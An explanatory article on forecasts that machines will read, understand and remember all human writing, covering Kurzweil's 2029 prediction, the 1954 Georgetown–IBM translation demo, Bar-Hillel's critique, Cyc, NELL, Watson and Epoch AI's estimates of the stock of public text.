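# Forecasts of when machines will read, understand and remember all human writing and code

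## What the forecast claims and how it could be tested

Since the 1950s, researchers and inventors have predicted when computers would read and understand human writing. Some of their forecasts concern a single task, such as translating a page or answering questions about a story. The boldest are that machines will read, understand and remember everything people have written. Language models, the programs behind ChatGPT and similar services, come closest today. They learn from very large collections of text and computer code and can answer questions about much of it. Whether they fulfil the forecasts depends a good deal on what "read", "understand", "remember" and "all" mean.

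### Kurzweil's forecast for 2029

The fullest dated version of the forecast comes from Ray Kurzweil, an American inventor whose early companies built scanners, speech recognisers and a machine that reads print aloud to blind people. His book *The Age of Spiritual Machines* (1999) has a chapter for each of the years 2009, 2019, 2029 and 2099, written as if from that year. In the 2029 chapter, under "Education", he writes, "Computers have read all available human and machine-generated literature and multimedia material". He includes sound, images and virtual experiences as well as written works. In the same passage, he predicts that automated agents will learn without people feeding them information, and that machines will share what they know with one another far more easily than humans can.

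That sentence mentions only reading. The Prologue covers understanding and memory. In it, Kurzweil expects computers to read on their own by the second decade of the century, "understanding and modeling what they have read", after which people can have them read the world's books, magazines and scientific journals. He treats memory as something computers already have, saying that a computer can hold billions or even trillions of facts perfectly, while people struggle to remember a handful of phone numbers. In a dialogue at the end of the 2029 chapter, a woman living in that year describes her artificial companion, George, who downloads whatever knowledge he wants from the Web and makes it part of himself.

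Kurzweil based his dates on the growth of computing power. By his account, computers doubled in speed every three years at the start of the twentieth century, every two years in the 1950s and 1960s, and every twelve months by the late 1990s. He also judged the most advanced computers of 1999 to be about a million times simpler than the human brain. A factor of a million is twenty doublings, so at one doubling a year computers would match the brain's complexity in about 2019. Kurzweil says "around the year 2020". He allowed that his estimate of the gap could be wrong by one or two orders of magnitude (factors of ten), which at the same growth rate would move the date by only three to seven years. Exponential extrapolations look sturdy because even a very large error about the brain changes the date only slightly, as long as the doubling continues.

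He expected $1,000 in 1999 money to buy the capacity of about a thousand brains in 2029. He assumed that one brain performs 20 million billion (2 × 10^16) calculations per second, so a thousand brains perform 2 × 10^19. Going from one brain per $1,000 in 2019 to a thousand in 2029 takes ten doublings in ten years, which is the pace he had described. His figures for the previous decade require faster growth. He expected a $1,000 computer to perform about a trillion calculations per second in 2009, and reaching one brain by 2019 would take a 20,000-fold increase, or a doubling roughly every eight months.

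This arithmetic does not cover reading. Kurzweil conceded that hardware with the brain's capacity would not by itself produce human flexibility, and that the software mattered just as much. He thought engineers might get that software by scanning a brain and copying its circuits. Or they might train large neural networks (programs built from many simple connected units, loosely modelled on neurons), in combination with other methods, until the networks could understand written documents. Today's language models were made by training on text, without brain scans, so the second route has held up rather well. But the Prologue does not estimate how much text there is or how long a machine would need to read it. Kurzweil seems to have assumed that once a computer could understand one document, reading the rest was a matter of capacity.

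Three years later, in *The Ascendance of Science and Technology* (2002), Kurzweil remarked that far fewer people now doubted the machines would be fast enough. He said the remaining dispute was over software, where he put his hopes in reverse-engineering the brain. His next book on the subject predicted a "singularity", an upheaval of human society by machine intelligence, in about 2045. The research group AI Impacts reconstructed his case in *Kurzweil, The Singularity is Near* (2015) and found that the date still came largely from extrapolating hardware, together with a guess at how much computation such an upheaval would take. The 1999 book used much the same method, but with an estimate of the computation needed for one brain in place of that guess.

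Kurzweil's later accounts of the forecast differ from the book. Speaking to Science Friday about *The Singularity Is Nearer*, he summed up his 1999 prediction as machines passing the Turing test by 2029 (holding a text conversation that a judge cannot tell from a person's) and reaching artificial general intelligence (AGI), the ability to do anything a human can do. He left out the library. NAB Amplify reports that he also told a TED audience he had arrived at 2029 by assuming AGI would need about a trillion calculations per second. In the book, that is the predicted speed of a home computer in 2009, and the figure for one brain is 20,000 times higher. He may have been simplifying for the stage, but the book is the better guide to what he predicted in 1999.

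### What he set out to build at Google

Kurzweil joined Google around the start of 2013 and later led a team there as a director of engineering. Machine reading became a work project for him. Search Engine Land's *Ray Kurzweil’s Job At Google* quotes his aim of having computers "read everything on the web and every page of every book" and then answer users' questions in an intelligent dialogue. Such a search engine would respond to what an article means, whereas existing ones picked up its words.

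Kurzweil acknowledged that much work remained. In a *Guardian* interview excerpted in Slashdot's *Ray Kurzweil Talks Google's Big Plans For Artificial Intelligence*, he said that Watson, IBM's question-answering system, read any single page poorly but had read 200 million of them, without understanding the implications. He wanted Google's computers to read tens of billions of pages, at least fifty times as many, and to read them better. *Google’s Ray Kurzweil Envisions New Era of Search* (Rosenbush, 2014) quotes him as saying that Google could already read "with a little bit of understanding". In June 2014, according to MIT Technology Review (2014), he told an audience that progress was good and that users would be able to trust the software to return a fully reasoned answer instead of a list of links.

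The World Economic Forum's *Google’s new AI scans thousands of books to answer your questions* (2018) describes Talk to Books, a public tool that took a question and searched for a sentence that sounded like a plausible reply. The results ranged "from goofy to profound". Kurzweil wrote on his blog that the tool used natural language understanding, a standard term in the field, though it worked by matching a question to sentences that other people had written. It covered thousands of books, far short of every page of every book.

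### Reading without understanding, and other combinations

Kurzweil's remark about Watson treats reading and understanding as separate abilities, and memory is separate from both. A program can read and remember a whole book without understanding it, as when it builds a search index by recording the pages on which each word occurs. With an index of *Moby-Dick*, it can find every mention of the whale instantly and without error, even years later. But it cannot explain why Ahab hunts the whale, and a search for that question only returns pages on which those words appear.

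Machines also commonly read text without remembering it. A machine that reads print aloud processes every word but need not store any of them. A language model can correctly explain which party bears the risk in a contract that a user pastes in, yet retain nothing of the contract the next day.

Here, a system *reads* a text if it processes the text itself rather than a summary or catalogue entry. It *understands* the text to the extent that it can do what a competent reader could: explain it, draw out consequences the writer left unstated, and notice where it conflicts with another text. It *remembers* the text if it can use the content later without being given the text again. This definition of understanding is based on performance and leaves aside whether the machine has any inner grasp of meaning, which philosophers have long disputed. Understanding in this sense still comes in degrees,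 which is a problem for a forecast that must turn out true or false.

### What "all" could cover

The narrowest reasonable meaning of "all" is public digital text: the web pages, digitised books, articles and code that anyone can reach through the internet. A machine could finish this if someone set a cut-off date, because the amount is enormous but finite. The obstacles are cost, copyright and pages that disappear before a program copies them.

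All surviving writing is a much larger body that includes unscanned paper, private letters and diaries, company files and closed state archives. What survives from before any given date is also finite, so a machine could in principle finish it, and the amount shrinks slightly as paper burns or rots. But somebody would have to scan every sheet, and every owner would have to agree, so completion by 2029, or by any date, is very hard to believe.

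Human writing also includes everything people will write from now on. No machine can finish that, because people write more each day. A system can only keep up, and the natural measure is the delay, in hours or months, between a text's publication and the moment the system can use it.

Kurzweil stays close to the narrow meaning by using the word "available", though he never says available to whom. His Google aim adds every page of every book, including books that exist only on paper, but leaves out the letters and the archives. The phrase "machine-generated" broadens the claim. If computers must also read what computers write, the amount they have to read grows as they write, which makes a fixed cut-off date even more important. He does not mention program code in the sentence, but a present-day test ought to include it, because people write code too and language models learn from it alongside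 prose.

### How a language model learns from text

Before a language model processes text, software cuts it into *tokens*, which are short words or pieces of longer ones. A token averages about 0.8 of an English word, so a novel of 100,000 words comes to about 125,000 tokens. The model's basic task is to predict the next token from the ones before it.

Take the words "The ship put out to". The model assigns a probability to every token in its vocabulary: perhaps 0.5 to "sea", 0.01 to "lunch", and so on. The training program then compares this with the token that actually follows. If the text continues with "sea", the penalty is the negative natural logarithm of the probability the model gave to "sea", here −ln 0.5, or about 0.69. Had the model given "sea" only 0.01, the penalty would have been about 4.6. For a text of T tokens, training tries to make the average penalty small:

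L = −(1/T) × Σ ln p(token t | tokens before t)

The probabilities depend on the model's *parameters*, the adjustable numbers inside it, which together are called its *weights*. Large models have many billions of parameters. After each batch of text, the training program calculates whether raising or lowering each parameter slightly would have reduced the penalty, and adjusts it accordingly. It repeats this over the whole *training corpus*, the body of text and code from which the model learns. A great deal of knowledge helps in predicting text. For example, if the last word of a detective story is the murderer's name, following the plot helps to predict it. Researchers use tests of understanding to try to find out how much of a model's success comes from following the plot and how much comes from simpler patterns in the wording.

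After this training, developers usually train the model further to follow instructions, and then fix its parameters. To write an answer, the model predicts a token, adds it to the text, predicts another, and so on. The *context window* is the most input the model can take at one time, including the user's question and any accompanying documents. Developers also give its size in tokens. A window of one million tokens holds about 800,000 English words, or eight novels of the length above.

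A language model can take in a book in two ways. If the book was in the training corpus, training on it slightly changed the model's parameters, and the model keeps whatever those changes preserved, but it has no stored copy of the book to open. If a user puts the book in the context window, the model can use the exact words, but its parameters don't change, so it keeps nothing once the text leaves the window. Kurzweil's George, who downloads knowledge and keeps it, combines the permanence of the parameters with the exactness of the context window.

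Researchers compare systems using *benchmarks*, which are fixed sets of tasks with a scoring rule. A reading benchmark might consist of a thousand questions about short passages, scored by the percentage answered correctly. The score is evidence of how well a system reads those passages and others like them, but weaker evidence of how well it reads a medieval charter or a million lines of banking software. If the questions and answers were in the training corpus, a high score may reflect memory rather than understanding.

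### What would settle it

A forecast needs *resolution criteria*, conditions stated in advance that decide whether it came true. Kurzweil's record is disputed partly because his predictions lacked them. According to *Machines of Loving Grace* (2025), he put his accuracy at 86 percent in 2010, while some independent estimates were much lower. Partisanship on either side probably explains some of the gap, but loosely worded predictions also leave honest graders room to disagree, since each must decide what a prediction meant before judging whether it came true.

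Some of the forecasts that *Machines of Loving Grace* counts in his favour are easier to grade than others. One was that a computer would beat a human at chess by 2000. Computers were already beating ordinary players, but everyone understood "a human" to mean the world champion, so there was little to argue about once a computer defeated Garry Kasparov in 1997. Another was that airborne drones would be commonplace in military conflicts by 2009, and a grader has to decide how many drones count as "commonplace".

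The 2029 forecast has no test as clear as a chess match against Garry Kasparov. "Computers" could mean a single system, or all the world's computers together, each having read some part. "Read" could mean that the text passed once through a training run. On the loosest interpretation, a few companies that had together processed most of the public Web could already claim success. On the strictest, a single unread diary would make the forecast false.

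A usable criterion somewhere between these might require that, by the end of 2029, a single system has processed at least 95 percent of the books in a named group of library catalogues. Examiners would then draw 1,000 of those books at random and ask the system one new question about each, with no copy of the book in its context window and no way to look it up. To pass, the system would have to answer as accurately as a person who has just finished reading the book. A sample of that size would fix the system's overall score to within about three percentage points, so examiners would not need to test every book. If the system could look the books up, the test would be much easier because it would not require the system to remember anything.

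Sampling requires a list to sample from. Libraries have catalogues and a copy of the Web has an index, but no one has a list of all private papers. A claim to have read all surviving writing would therefore be nearly impossible to verify, even if it were true. Kurzweil did accept written rules for another of his 2029 predictions, that a machine would pass the Turing test, when he bet on it against the software entrepreneur Mitchell Kapor.

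## Forecasts of machine reading from 1954 to 2015 and how they turned out

The target dates of several machine-reading forecasts have passed. None of the forecasts came with written rules for deciding whether it had come true, but most missed by so much that the loose wording hardly matters. The forecasters also disagreed about what machines lacked, from a larger dictionary and about a hundred rules in 1954 to a program that could teach itself from the Web by 2005.

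### The Georgetown–IBM translation demonstration

On 7 January 1954, an IBM 701 computer translated more than sixty Russian sentences into English at the company's headquarters in New York. Léon Dostert, who directed the languages institute at Georgetown University, had arranged the experiment with IBM. An operator who knew no Russian punched the sentences onto cards, and every six or seven seconds the machine printed a translation, such as "We transmit thoughts by means of speech."

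The program had a vocabulary of 250 items and six rules. IBM's *701 Translator* (1954), the press release for the event, explains how two of the rules worked. One chose between the meanings of a word. For example, the Russian preposition *o* can mean "about" or "of", and after *nauka* ("science") it means "of". The linguists therefore gave *o* the code 141 and *nauka* the code 242. When the program met a 141, it looked back for a 241 or a 242. If it found a 241, it printed the first translation listed for *o*, and if it found a 242, it printed the second, so here it printed "science of". Another rule used a different pair of codes to reverse *gyeneral mayor* into "major general". The other four inserted words that English needs and Russian lacks, omitted words that English doesn't need, chose a translation based on the following word, and translated words that match one for one.

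The procedure required no knowledge of science or generals, because the linguists had already done the understanding when they chose the codes. Before the demonstration, they gave the same instructions on paper to government officials and others in Washington who knew no Russian, and these people also produced correct translations.

Dostert told his audience that nobody could yet put a Russian book in at one end and get an English book out at the other. But he said that in five years, perhaps three, electronic translation "in important functional areas of several languages may well be an accomplished fact", which put the date between 1957 and 1959. He expected to get there by extending the same method, with a separate dictionary for each technical field and perhaps a hundred rules for scientific and technical writing. Ubell (1954), who covered the event for the *New York Herald Tribune*,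 reported that Dostert also thought machines able to read printed text might arrive in three to five years, and that complete libraries of Western technical works could then go to countries without much industry.

Some newspaper coverage went further than Dostert's forecast. In the *New York Times* article *Russian is turned into English by a fast electronic translator*, Plumb (1954) wrote that there was no foreseeable limit to the number of words the device could store or the languages it could handle. The *Christian Science Monitor* quoted Dostert's cautious wording but also reported that IBM and Georgetown expected electronic "brains" to be translating all languages within a few years.

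The historian John Hutchins later reconstructed the system from its builders' accounts. His paper *The first public demonstration of machine translation* shows that the sentences contained no negatives, questions or subordinate clauses. Each Russian item had at most two English equivalents, and the rules depended only on neighbouring words. With a larger dictionary, the program could have translated more chemistry sentences, provided they followed the same few patterns, as in "They obtain iron out of ore". The program could translate the sentences about politics and military courts, which the newspapers preferred, because the linguists had written dictionary entries to suit them.

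Dostert also wanted to attract research money, and he did. Through the National Science Foundation, the Central Intelligence Agency gave Georgetown about $400,000 over three years and later nearly $1.5 million more. The enlarged team studied the 1954 coding for a few months, then abandoned it. From 1963, Euratom, the European atomic energy body, had a later Georgetown system, but people had to correct its output. In 1966 ALPAC, a committee set up by the American funders, found "no immediate or predictable prospect of useful machine translation".

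ALPAC was a little unfair. It compared later output with sentences from the 1954 system and concluded that quality had fallen. But, as Hutchins points out, the 1954 system was designed for a small range of sentences, while later systems had to translate whatever text they were given. If "functional areas" is interpreted generously, Dostert was only a few years early, since by 1963 a machine was producing rough technical translations for people to correct. But the libraries of translated books didn't appear, and machine translations still needed a human editor.

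### Bar-Hillel's box in the pen

The best-known explanation of the failure came from Yehoshua Bar-Hillel, who had helped to start the field. The Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) hired him in 1951 to survey the prospects for machine translation, and he organised the field's first conference the next year. Dostert went to that conference as a sceptic and left determined to try an experiment. By the end of the decade, Bar-Hillel had himself become sceptical. In *A Demonstration of the Nonfeasibility of Fully Automatic High Quality Translation*, Bar-Hillel (1960) called the goal a dream that would not come true in the foreseeable future.

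In Bar-Hillel's example, Little John is looking for his toy box and finally finds it. The next sentence is "The box was in the pen." If "pen" can mean only a writing tool or an enclosure where small children play, any competent reader of English takes it to mean the enclosure. A translator has to make the same choice, because most languages use different words for the two. Bar-Hillel claimed that no existing or imaginable program would enable a computer to make that choice, except by a trick devised for this one sentence that would fail on the next.

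Most of Bar-Hillel's colleagues expected context to solve such problems. In a 1949 memorandum that did much to start the field, the American mathematician Warren Weaver had suggested that a reader who could see enough words on either side of an ambiguous word would always know its meaning. Bar-Hillel agreed that this was true of intelligent readers, for whom people write, but saw no reason to think it true of a computer. The story about John includes no information about size. Readers take "pen" to mean a playpen because they know that toy boxes are bigger than writing pens and smaller than playpens. Seeing more of the page would not help a program without that knowledge.

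He also argued against relying on which words tend to occur together. A program that did so might take "pen" to mean the writing instrument because "inkstand" appears nearby. That would be right for "The pen was in the inkstand" but wrong for "The inkstand was in the pen", which contains exactly the same words. The program would have to work out which object was inside the other and whether it could fit.

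When Bar-Hillel put this to colleagues, they usually asked why someone couldn't just supply the machine with the missing knowledge. He replied that the machine would need a "universal encyclopedia", an idea he thought hardly worth discussing, but he still explained why a store of facts would not be enough. Someone who knows that a room contains eight chairs also knows that it contains more than five, fewer than nine, fewer than ten, and so on without end. People infer these facts when they need them instead of storing each one, so a machine would also need a way to draw inferences. He granted that a machine might one day do this, but he knew of no serious proposal for making one do it as people do.

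Bar-Hillel admitted that he had no idea how often such sentences occurred and that a whole scientific article might contain none. But as long as some occurred, anyone promising the quality of a human translator would need a person to check the output. He also warned against measuring progress by the share of the work already done. If a program has settled sixteen words of a twenty-word Russian sentence and left three possible translations for each of the other four, 81 versions of the sentence remain, down from tens of thousands. Yet the last four words may need far more effort than the first sixteen. He thought a few percent of the work would stay out of reach whatever anyone did.

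Bar-Hillel proposed building systems in which machines do part of the translation and people do the rest. He believed promises of full automation were hindering this work. In an earlier version of the argument, Bar-Hillel (1959) complained that researchers were discouraging people from building useful systems by telling them an incomparably better one would arrive tomorrow.

Bar-Hillel's forecast held up well for decades. He was right that translation sometimes requires knowledge that isn't in the text, and that his contemporaries had no practical way to supply it. But "no imaginable program" was too strong. Language models now translate a great deal of ordinary text well, and they can choose the right meaning of "pen" in his example. Their success with that example proves little, because the sentence and its answer have been in print since 1960 and a model may have memorised both. Bar-Hillel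 also assumed that somebody would have to write the necessary knowledge down for the machine, whereas a language model picks up a good deal of it while learning to predict text.

### Minsky and the machine that would read Shakespeare

Ten years after Bar-Hillel's paper, a much bolder forecast appeared in *Life* magazine. Darrach (1970), in *Shaky, the first electronic person*, described a wheeled robot at the Stanford Research Institute that could find a wooden block and push it off a platform. According to Darrach, Marvin Minsky, a leading artificial intelligence researcher at MIT, told him that in three to eight years there would be "a machine with the general intelligence of an average human being". It would read Shakespeare, grease a car, tell a joke and have a fight. It would then start educating itself and reach the level of a genius within months, and a few months after that its powers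 would be incalculable.

The eight years ran out in 1978, and no computer was close to reading Shakespeare. The forecast also included no method for getting there. The robot understood about 100 words of written English, and Darrach wrote that no program could yet browse through a book and learn from it. In the autumn of 1970, Minsky and his colleague Seymour Papert had begun a two-year effort to get a computer to understand nursery rhymes. Papert remarked that it took a page of instructions to tell the machine that when Mary had a little lamb she did not have it for lunch. This is the same problem as the box in the pen, because "had" is ambiguous and readers settle its meaning with what they know about children and pets. If one verb in a nursery rhyme needs a page of instructions, *King Lear* will need a great many pages, and Darrach's article doesn't estimate how many.

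Minsky later maintained that Darrach had misquoted him. Mistakes in the article make this easier to believe. It gives Alan Turing's first name as Ronald and misspells the name of the robot, Shakey. Darrach, however, says he checked the forecast with other researchers. Many thought the timetable somewhat wishful, and "give us 15 years" was a common reply, but all agreed that such a machine would come. If Darrach reported their replies accurately, a forecast like this was not out of place in 1970, though the replies don't establish what Minsky said.

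The figure of three to eight years should probably be treated as Darrach's report of Minsky's view and not relied on heavily. The dispute matters more for Minsky's reputation than for the record of such forecasts, because the colleagues' more cautious forecast of fifteen years from 1970 also failed. No machine could read a play in 1985.

### Cyc and the plan to learn by reading

In 1984 the American computer scientist Douglas Lenat began to build something much like the universal encyclopedia that Bar-Hillel had dismissed. He had already written programs that invented concepts and used them to invent more complicated ones. Mitchell, Cohen and colleagues (2018) note in *Never-Ending Learning* that Lenat never ran these programs for long, because he had concluded they would soon stop improving. He came to believe that a program must know a great deal before it can learn much more.

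Lenat named his new project Cyc, from "encyclopedia", although it focused on what encyclopedias leave out because every reader knows it. Staff would enter common-sense knowledge by hand in a formal logical language, such as the fact that people stay dead once they die or that a container is larger than its contents. Lenat expected this stage to take about ten years, so that by the mid-1990s Cyc would have enough knowledge to interpret ordinary text. It would then gain most of its knowledge by reading, with people helping when it got stuck.

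Cyc's approach could handle Bar-Hillel's example of the chairs. If the system stores the fact that there are eight chairs, along with general rules about numbers, a reasoning program can work out when asked that there are more than five. The same approach would work for the box in the pen. From the usual sizes of toy boxes, writing pens and playpens, and the rule that a container must be larger than its contents, the program could infer that "pen" can't mean a writing pen.

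By the mid-1990s, Cyc held roughly a million hand-written statements, but the predicted switch to reading had not happened. Lenat moved the project into a company, Cycorp, and led it until his death in 2023, and its staff went on entering knowledge by hand. Other people found uses for Cyc in specialised databases and reasoning systems.

One weakness of the ten-year forecast was that nobody knew how much knowledge Cyc would need. To add a sentence to Cyc automatically, a program had to choose the right sense of each word, work out what the pronouns referred to and translate the result into logic. Each step could depend on common sense that the staff had not yet entered, and such gaps are hard to notice until a text needs the missing knowledge. Lenat could count the statements already in the system but not those still missing, so the forecast was a guess.

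### Mitchell's bet and the Never-Ending Language Learner

In "Reading the Web", a 2005 article in *AI Magazine*, Tom Mitchell of Carnegie Mellon University offered to bet a lobster dinner that by 2015 a computer program would be able to read most of the facts on the Web. He specified a body of text, a proportion and a year, which made his forecast better than the earlier ones in at least one respect. It was also much closer than Dostert's or Minsky's to the claim that machines will read everything.

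Mitchell's group then tried to build the reader. The Never-Ending Language Learner (NELL) started in January 2010 and ran day and night for years. In his slides *Raising a Computer*, Mitchell said he was placing half his research bets on imaging the brain as it processes language and half on raising an agent of this kind to read the Web. The group reversed Lenat's order of work by giving NELL very little initial knowledge and relying on it to collect the rest from text.

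They first gave the system a list of categories, such as cities and sports, and a list of relations between members of categories, such as which athlete plays which sport. They supplied about a dozen examples of each category and relation, which for sports might include "baseball" and "soccer". They also gave it 500 million Web pages and access to 100,000 Google searches a day. In 2018, Mitchell and colleagues reported that the system had 293 categories and 461 relations.

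NELL then looked for more members of each category, using several programs with different kinds of evidence. To find cities, for example, one program collected phrases that appear around known cities, such as "mayor of", and looked for other names that appear with those phrases. Another used spelling, since a name ending in "burgh" is quite likely to be a city. A third looked for Web pages that listed a name alongside cities already in the collection. Others ran new searches or compared images.

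Any one of these programs, learning alone from a dozen examples, would soon have made mistakes, so NELL's makers linked them through what they called coupling constraints. Programs judging the same name from different evidence were supposed to agree. A member of a narrow category had to belong to the broader one too, so every beverage also had to be a food. Some categories excluded each other, so a beverage could not be a city. A relation between a zoo and its city had to link a zoo to a city. NELL also searched its own collection for general rules and used these as further checks. One such rule might be that an athlete who plays for a team plays in that team's league. More than a million constraints connected over 4,100 learning tasks. Breaking a constraint counted against a candidate fact but did not automatically rule it out.

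A central program, the knowledge integrator, gathered the proposals and assigned each a level of confidence. Mitchell and colleagues call every stored item a "belief", whatever its confidence. They count a belief as high-confidence if one of the programs gave it at least 0.9 on a scale from 0 to 1, or several programs proposed it independently. After each round, NELL retrained all the programs on the updated collection. It had completed 1,064 rounds by July 2017.

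NELL retrained on its own conclusions, which let it grow without much human labour but also let mistakes spread. It correctly learned that "quarterback" and "first base" are positions in sport, then somehow learned that phrases ending in "layer" are too, and added "defence layer" and "cloud layer". It also classified Internet cookies as baked goods, and a run of further errors followed. The constraints could catch a mistake only when it conflicted with something else, so an error stayed if several programs made it. Mitchell and colleagues acknowledge that such a system can detect whether it is consistent but cannot directly detect whether it is correct. People had to help by marking about 85,000 beliefs as wrong in the first 802 rounds, which is modest supervision for a collection of that size.

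NELL did improve at reading. Its makers had versions of the system from 12 points in its history generate new beliefs, and checked about 11,000 of them by hand. Accuracy rose over the years while the collection grew, but it varied widely by subject. Of the thousand beliefs about rivers or body parts to which NELL gave the highest confidence scores, well over 95 percent were right. For the capital cities of countries, the figure was well below half.

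NELL's main reported result was a collection of about 120 million beliefs. In July 2017 the count was closer to 117 million, of which 3.81 million, or about 3 percent, were high-confidence. The rest were candidates still under consideration, and many were wrong. New beliefs were also getting harder to find. NELL depended on repetition, so it found facts stated on many pages before those stated on only a few. For emotions, it began with words like "gladness" and "loneliness" and later added "cavilingness" and some phrases that don't name emotions. It also kept searching for new countries long after it had found nearly all of them, because it had little ability to detect when a task was finished.

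Mitchell would have lost his dinner bet. Two years after the deadline, NELL had about one belief for every four pages it started with, even counting every candidate as correct. Counting only high-confidence beliefs, it had one for about every 130 pages. Pages often repeat one another, so these ratios understate how much of the distinct content NELL had captured. But NELL also could not record most kinds of fact. A news report might explain that a minister resigned because a newspaper had published her letters, after she had twice denied writing them. NELL would have lost most of that sentence, because its relations joined pairs of things and it had no methods for reasoning about time. It read only English, and its makers listed close reading of individual sentences as future work.

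Mitchell's forecast was not limited to NELL, so another program could have won the bet, but nothing available in 2015 came close. NELL processed an enormous number of pages and stored what it extracted in a form that people could inspect and correct, but it fell short of the forecast because it extracted very little from each page.

### Watson and the return of the forecasts

While NELL was running, IBM built a far more famous reading machine, Watson. In February 2011 it beat two former champions, Ken Jennings and Brad Rutter, at *Jeopardy!*, an American television quiz whose clues are full of wordplay. Watson played without an Internet connection, using a large store of text prepared in advance. For each clue it searched the store, listed many possible answers, scored the evidence for each in many ways, and pressed the buzzer only if its confidence in the best answer was high enough.

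Watson's most famous mistake came in the category "U.S. Cities". The clue described a city whose largest airport is named after a World War II hero and whose second largest is named after a battle. Watson answered Toronto instead of Chicago. It had low confidence in this answer, but every player must answer in the final round. Watson still won easily, because for most clues a document it had stored connected the right answer with the words of the clue.

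After Watson beat the best human players with answers drawn from text, it was easy to imagine the next machine reading more pages and reading them properly. Kurzweil argued this when he described his plans at Google, though he admitted that Watson read any single page badly. Critics, including Gary Marcus and Ernest Davis, have objected to other claims about machine reading on similar grounds, arguing that a system may find the right passage without being able to infer what it implies.

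### Why the forecasts missed

Except for Kurzweil, who in 1999 allowed thirty years, these forecasters expected success within about a decade, or fifteen years in the case of the colleagues whom Darrach consulted. Those who gave the shorter dates seem to have watched a system do well on the material that suited it best and assumed it would progress as quickly on the rest. Dostert's linguists had chosen their own sentences. NELL found the most common facts first, so its early growth was a poor guide to how it would do with rare ones. Bar-Hillel had described this mistake in 1960, and researchers kept making it after they had read him.

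These projects failed for different reasons. Dostert needed far more knowledge about the world than he had expected. Lenat understood this need, but he relied on people to type the knowledge in, and they were too slow. NELL collected facts quickly enough but could not understand even a single paragraph. Each project removed an obstacle that had stopped an earlier one, or at least identified it, so this record doesn't mean the next prediction must fail in the same way.

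Dostert, Lenat, Mitchell and their strongest critic, Bar-Hillel, all expected a reading machine to hold its knowledge in a form that people had designed, as rules, logical statements or lists of facts. Language models instead hold their knowledge across billions of parameters, which has made them much better readers than NELL or Watson. It has also made a bet like Mitchell's harder to settle, because a judge could count what was in NELL's collection but can find out what a language model has retained only by asking it the right questions.

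## How much text exists and how much models have read

NELL started with 500 million web pages, or a little under one trillion tokens at the average page length. Developers have since trained language models on more than thirty times as much text. How close that is to all human writing and code depends on the total, which nobody can count directly.

The best-known estimate comes from Epoch AI, a research group that studies trends in artificial intelligence. In *Will we run out of data?*, Villalobos, Ho and colleagues (2022) compared the stock of public text written by people with the amount developers use for training, and forecast when the two would be equal. In a 2024 revision with the same title, they put the date at about 2028, with an 80 percent chance that it falls between 2026 and 2032.

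Epoch's projection is much narrower than a forecast that a machine will have read everything public by about 2028, because of how Epoch defines the stock of text.

### Counting the public Web

Epoch's formula multiplies three quantities and allows for growth:

stock in year y = pages × bytes per page × tokens per byte × (1 + g)^(y − 2024)

Here g is the yearly growth rate, and a byte is the storage needed for one ordinary English letter.

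The number of pages is the hardest part to estimate. Villalobos and colleagues at Epoch used the size of Google's index, the list of pages its search engine can return, and inferred that size from the number of results for particular words. If "lighthouse" appears on one in every 10,000 pages in a large sample of the Web, and Google reports 25 million results for it, the index should hold about 250 billion pages. They did this with 100 words, from common to rare, and got a median of 250 billion pages, with a 95 percent interval from 100 billion to 1.2 trillion. The method relies on Google's result counts, which are rather unreliable. The counts that Google supplies to programmers are about twice as high as those on its ordinary results pages.

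For the length of a page, they used Common Crawl, a free archive of Web pages that many developers train on. Its average page has about 7,000 bytes of plain text, and a token takes up about 4 bytes. For 2024, that gives

250 billion × 7,000 ÷ 4 ≈ 440 trillion tokens

The published median is higher, at 510 trillion. It comes from a simulation that drew each input many times from a range of plausible values. The ranges for pages and for tokens per byte extend further above their central values than below them, which probably explains the difference. The 95 percent interval runs from 130 trillion to 2,100 trillion.

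They settled on a growth rate of 0 to 10 percent a year. Google's index seems to have stayed about the same size for a decade even though people publish new pages every day, possibly because old pages disappear about as fast as new ones appear. Studies of broken links find that between 2 and 16 percent of links stop working each year. Some of that content moves to a new address, but some is lost for good, so a machine that starts reading the public Web today has already missed part of it.

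A search index also leaves out whatever a search engine cannot reach, such as most of what people post on Facebook. To estimate the size of the whole Web, Epoch started from the number of Internet users and the amount each one writes. It estimated that people uploaded between 180 trillion and 500 trillion tokens in 2024, and 3,100 trillion over all years, with an interval from 1,900 trillion to 5,200 trillion.

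### From raw text to usable text

Developers do not want most of this text. Common Crawl contains duplicates, advertisements and garbled pages, and models often perform better when developers remove them. Epoch considers one collection of text higher in quality than another of similar size if it produces a better model. In one experiment that Villalobos and colleagues relied on, keeping about 10 percent of the original Web text gave the best results. Another group discarded much less. From such results, Villalobos and colleagues judged that, after removing duplicates, developers could use 10 to 40 percent of the remaining Web text without much loss in performance.

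Epoch then adjusted the stock upwards, because a model can learn more from a text by training on it again, though each pass helps less. Other researchers had found that repetition could make a collection at most as useful as 3 to 15 times as much new text. Epoch lowered the upper figure to 5, because getting close to 15 would take a wastefully large number of passes.

As a rough calculation, 20 percent of 510 trillion tokens is about 100 trillion. If repetition makes each of these worth three, the total is about 300 trillion. This is Epoch's central estimate of the *effective stock*, the amount of usable public human text after both adjustments, with a 90 percent interval of 100 trillion to 1,000 trillion.

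A developer could therefore use up the effective stock while training on only about 100 trillion distinct tokens, a fifth of the indexed Web. Even if the forecast comes true in every detail, that will not mean any model has read the whole public Web. Few people would think a model had to read advertisements to have read everything, but a filter designed to improve a model's performance can also remove readable writing, such as a village newsletter or a dull but accurate parts manual.

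### When demand would catch up

The largest training corpora that developers had disclosed by early 2024 held around 10 trillion tokens. Corpora had grown by a factor of about 2.4 a year since 2010. If that growth continued, they would reach 24 trillion tokens in 2025, 58 trillion in 2026, 138 trillion in 2027 and 332 trillion in 2028, passing 300 trillion after almost four years.

Epoch's second projection starts from computing power. Training a model takes about 6 calculations per parameter for each token, so a model with N parameters and D tokens needs C = 6ND calculations. Earlier research had found that, for a fixed amount of computing, the best results come from about 20 tokens per parameter. Substituting N = D/20 gives C = 6D²/20, and therefore

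D = √(20C/6)

With 5 × 10^28 calculations, this comes to about 410 trillion tokens. Epoch expected developers to reach that amount of computing in 2028 and gave the two projections equal weight in its forecast.

Many developers use more text than this rule recommends, because a smaller model trained on more text costs less to run, which matters if millions of people will use it. Villalobos and colleagues calculated that developers would exhaust the stock by 2027 if they used five times the recommended number of tokens per parameter, and by 2025 if they used a hundred times that number. Meta used about ten times the recommended number for the larger of two Llama 3 models.

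The interval for the effective stock spans a factor of ten, but at 2.4 times a year, that is only about two years and eight months of growth. Rapid growth also makes Kurzweil's dates insensitive to errors about the brain.

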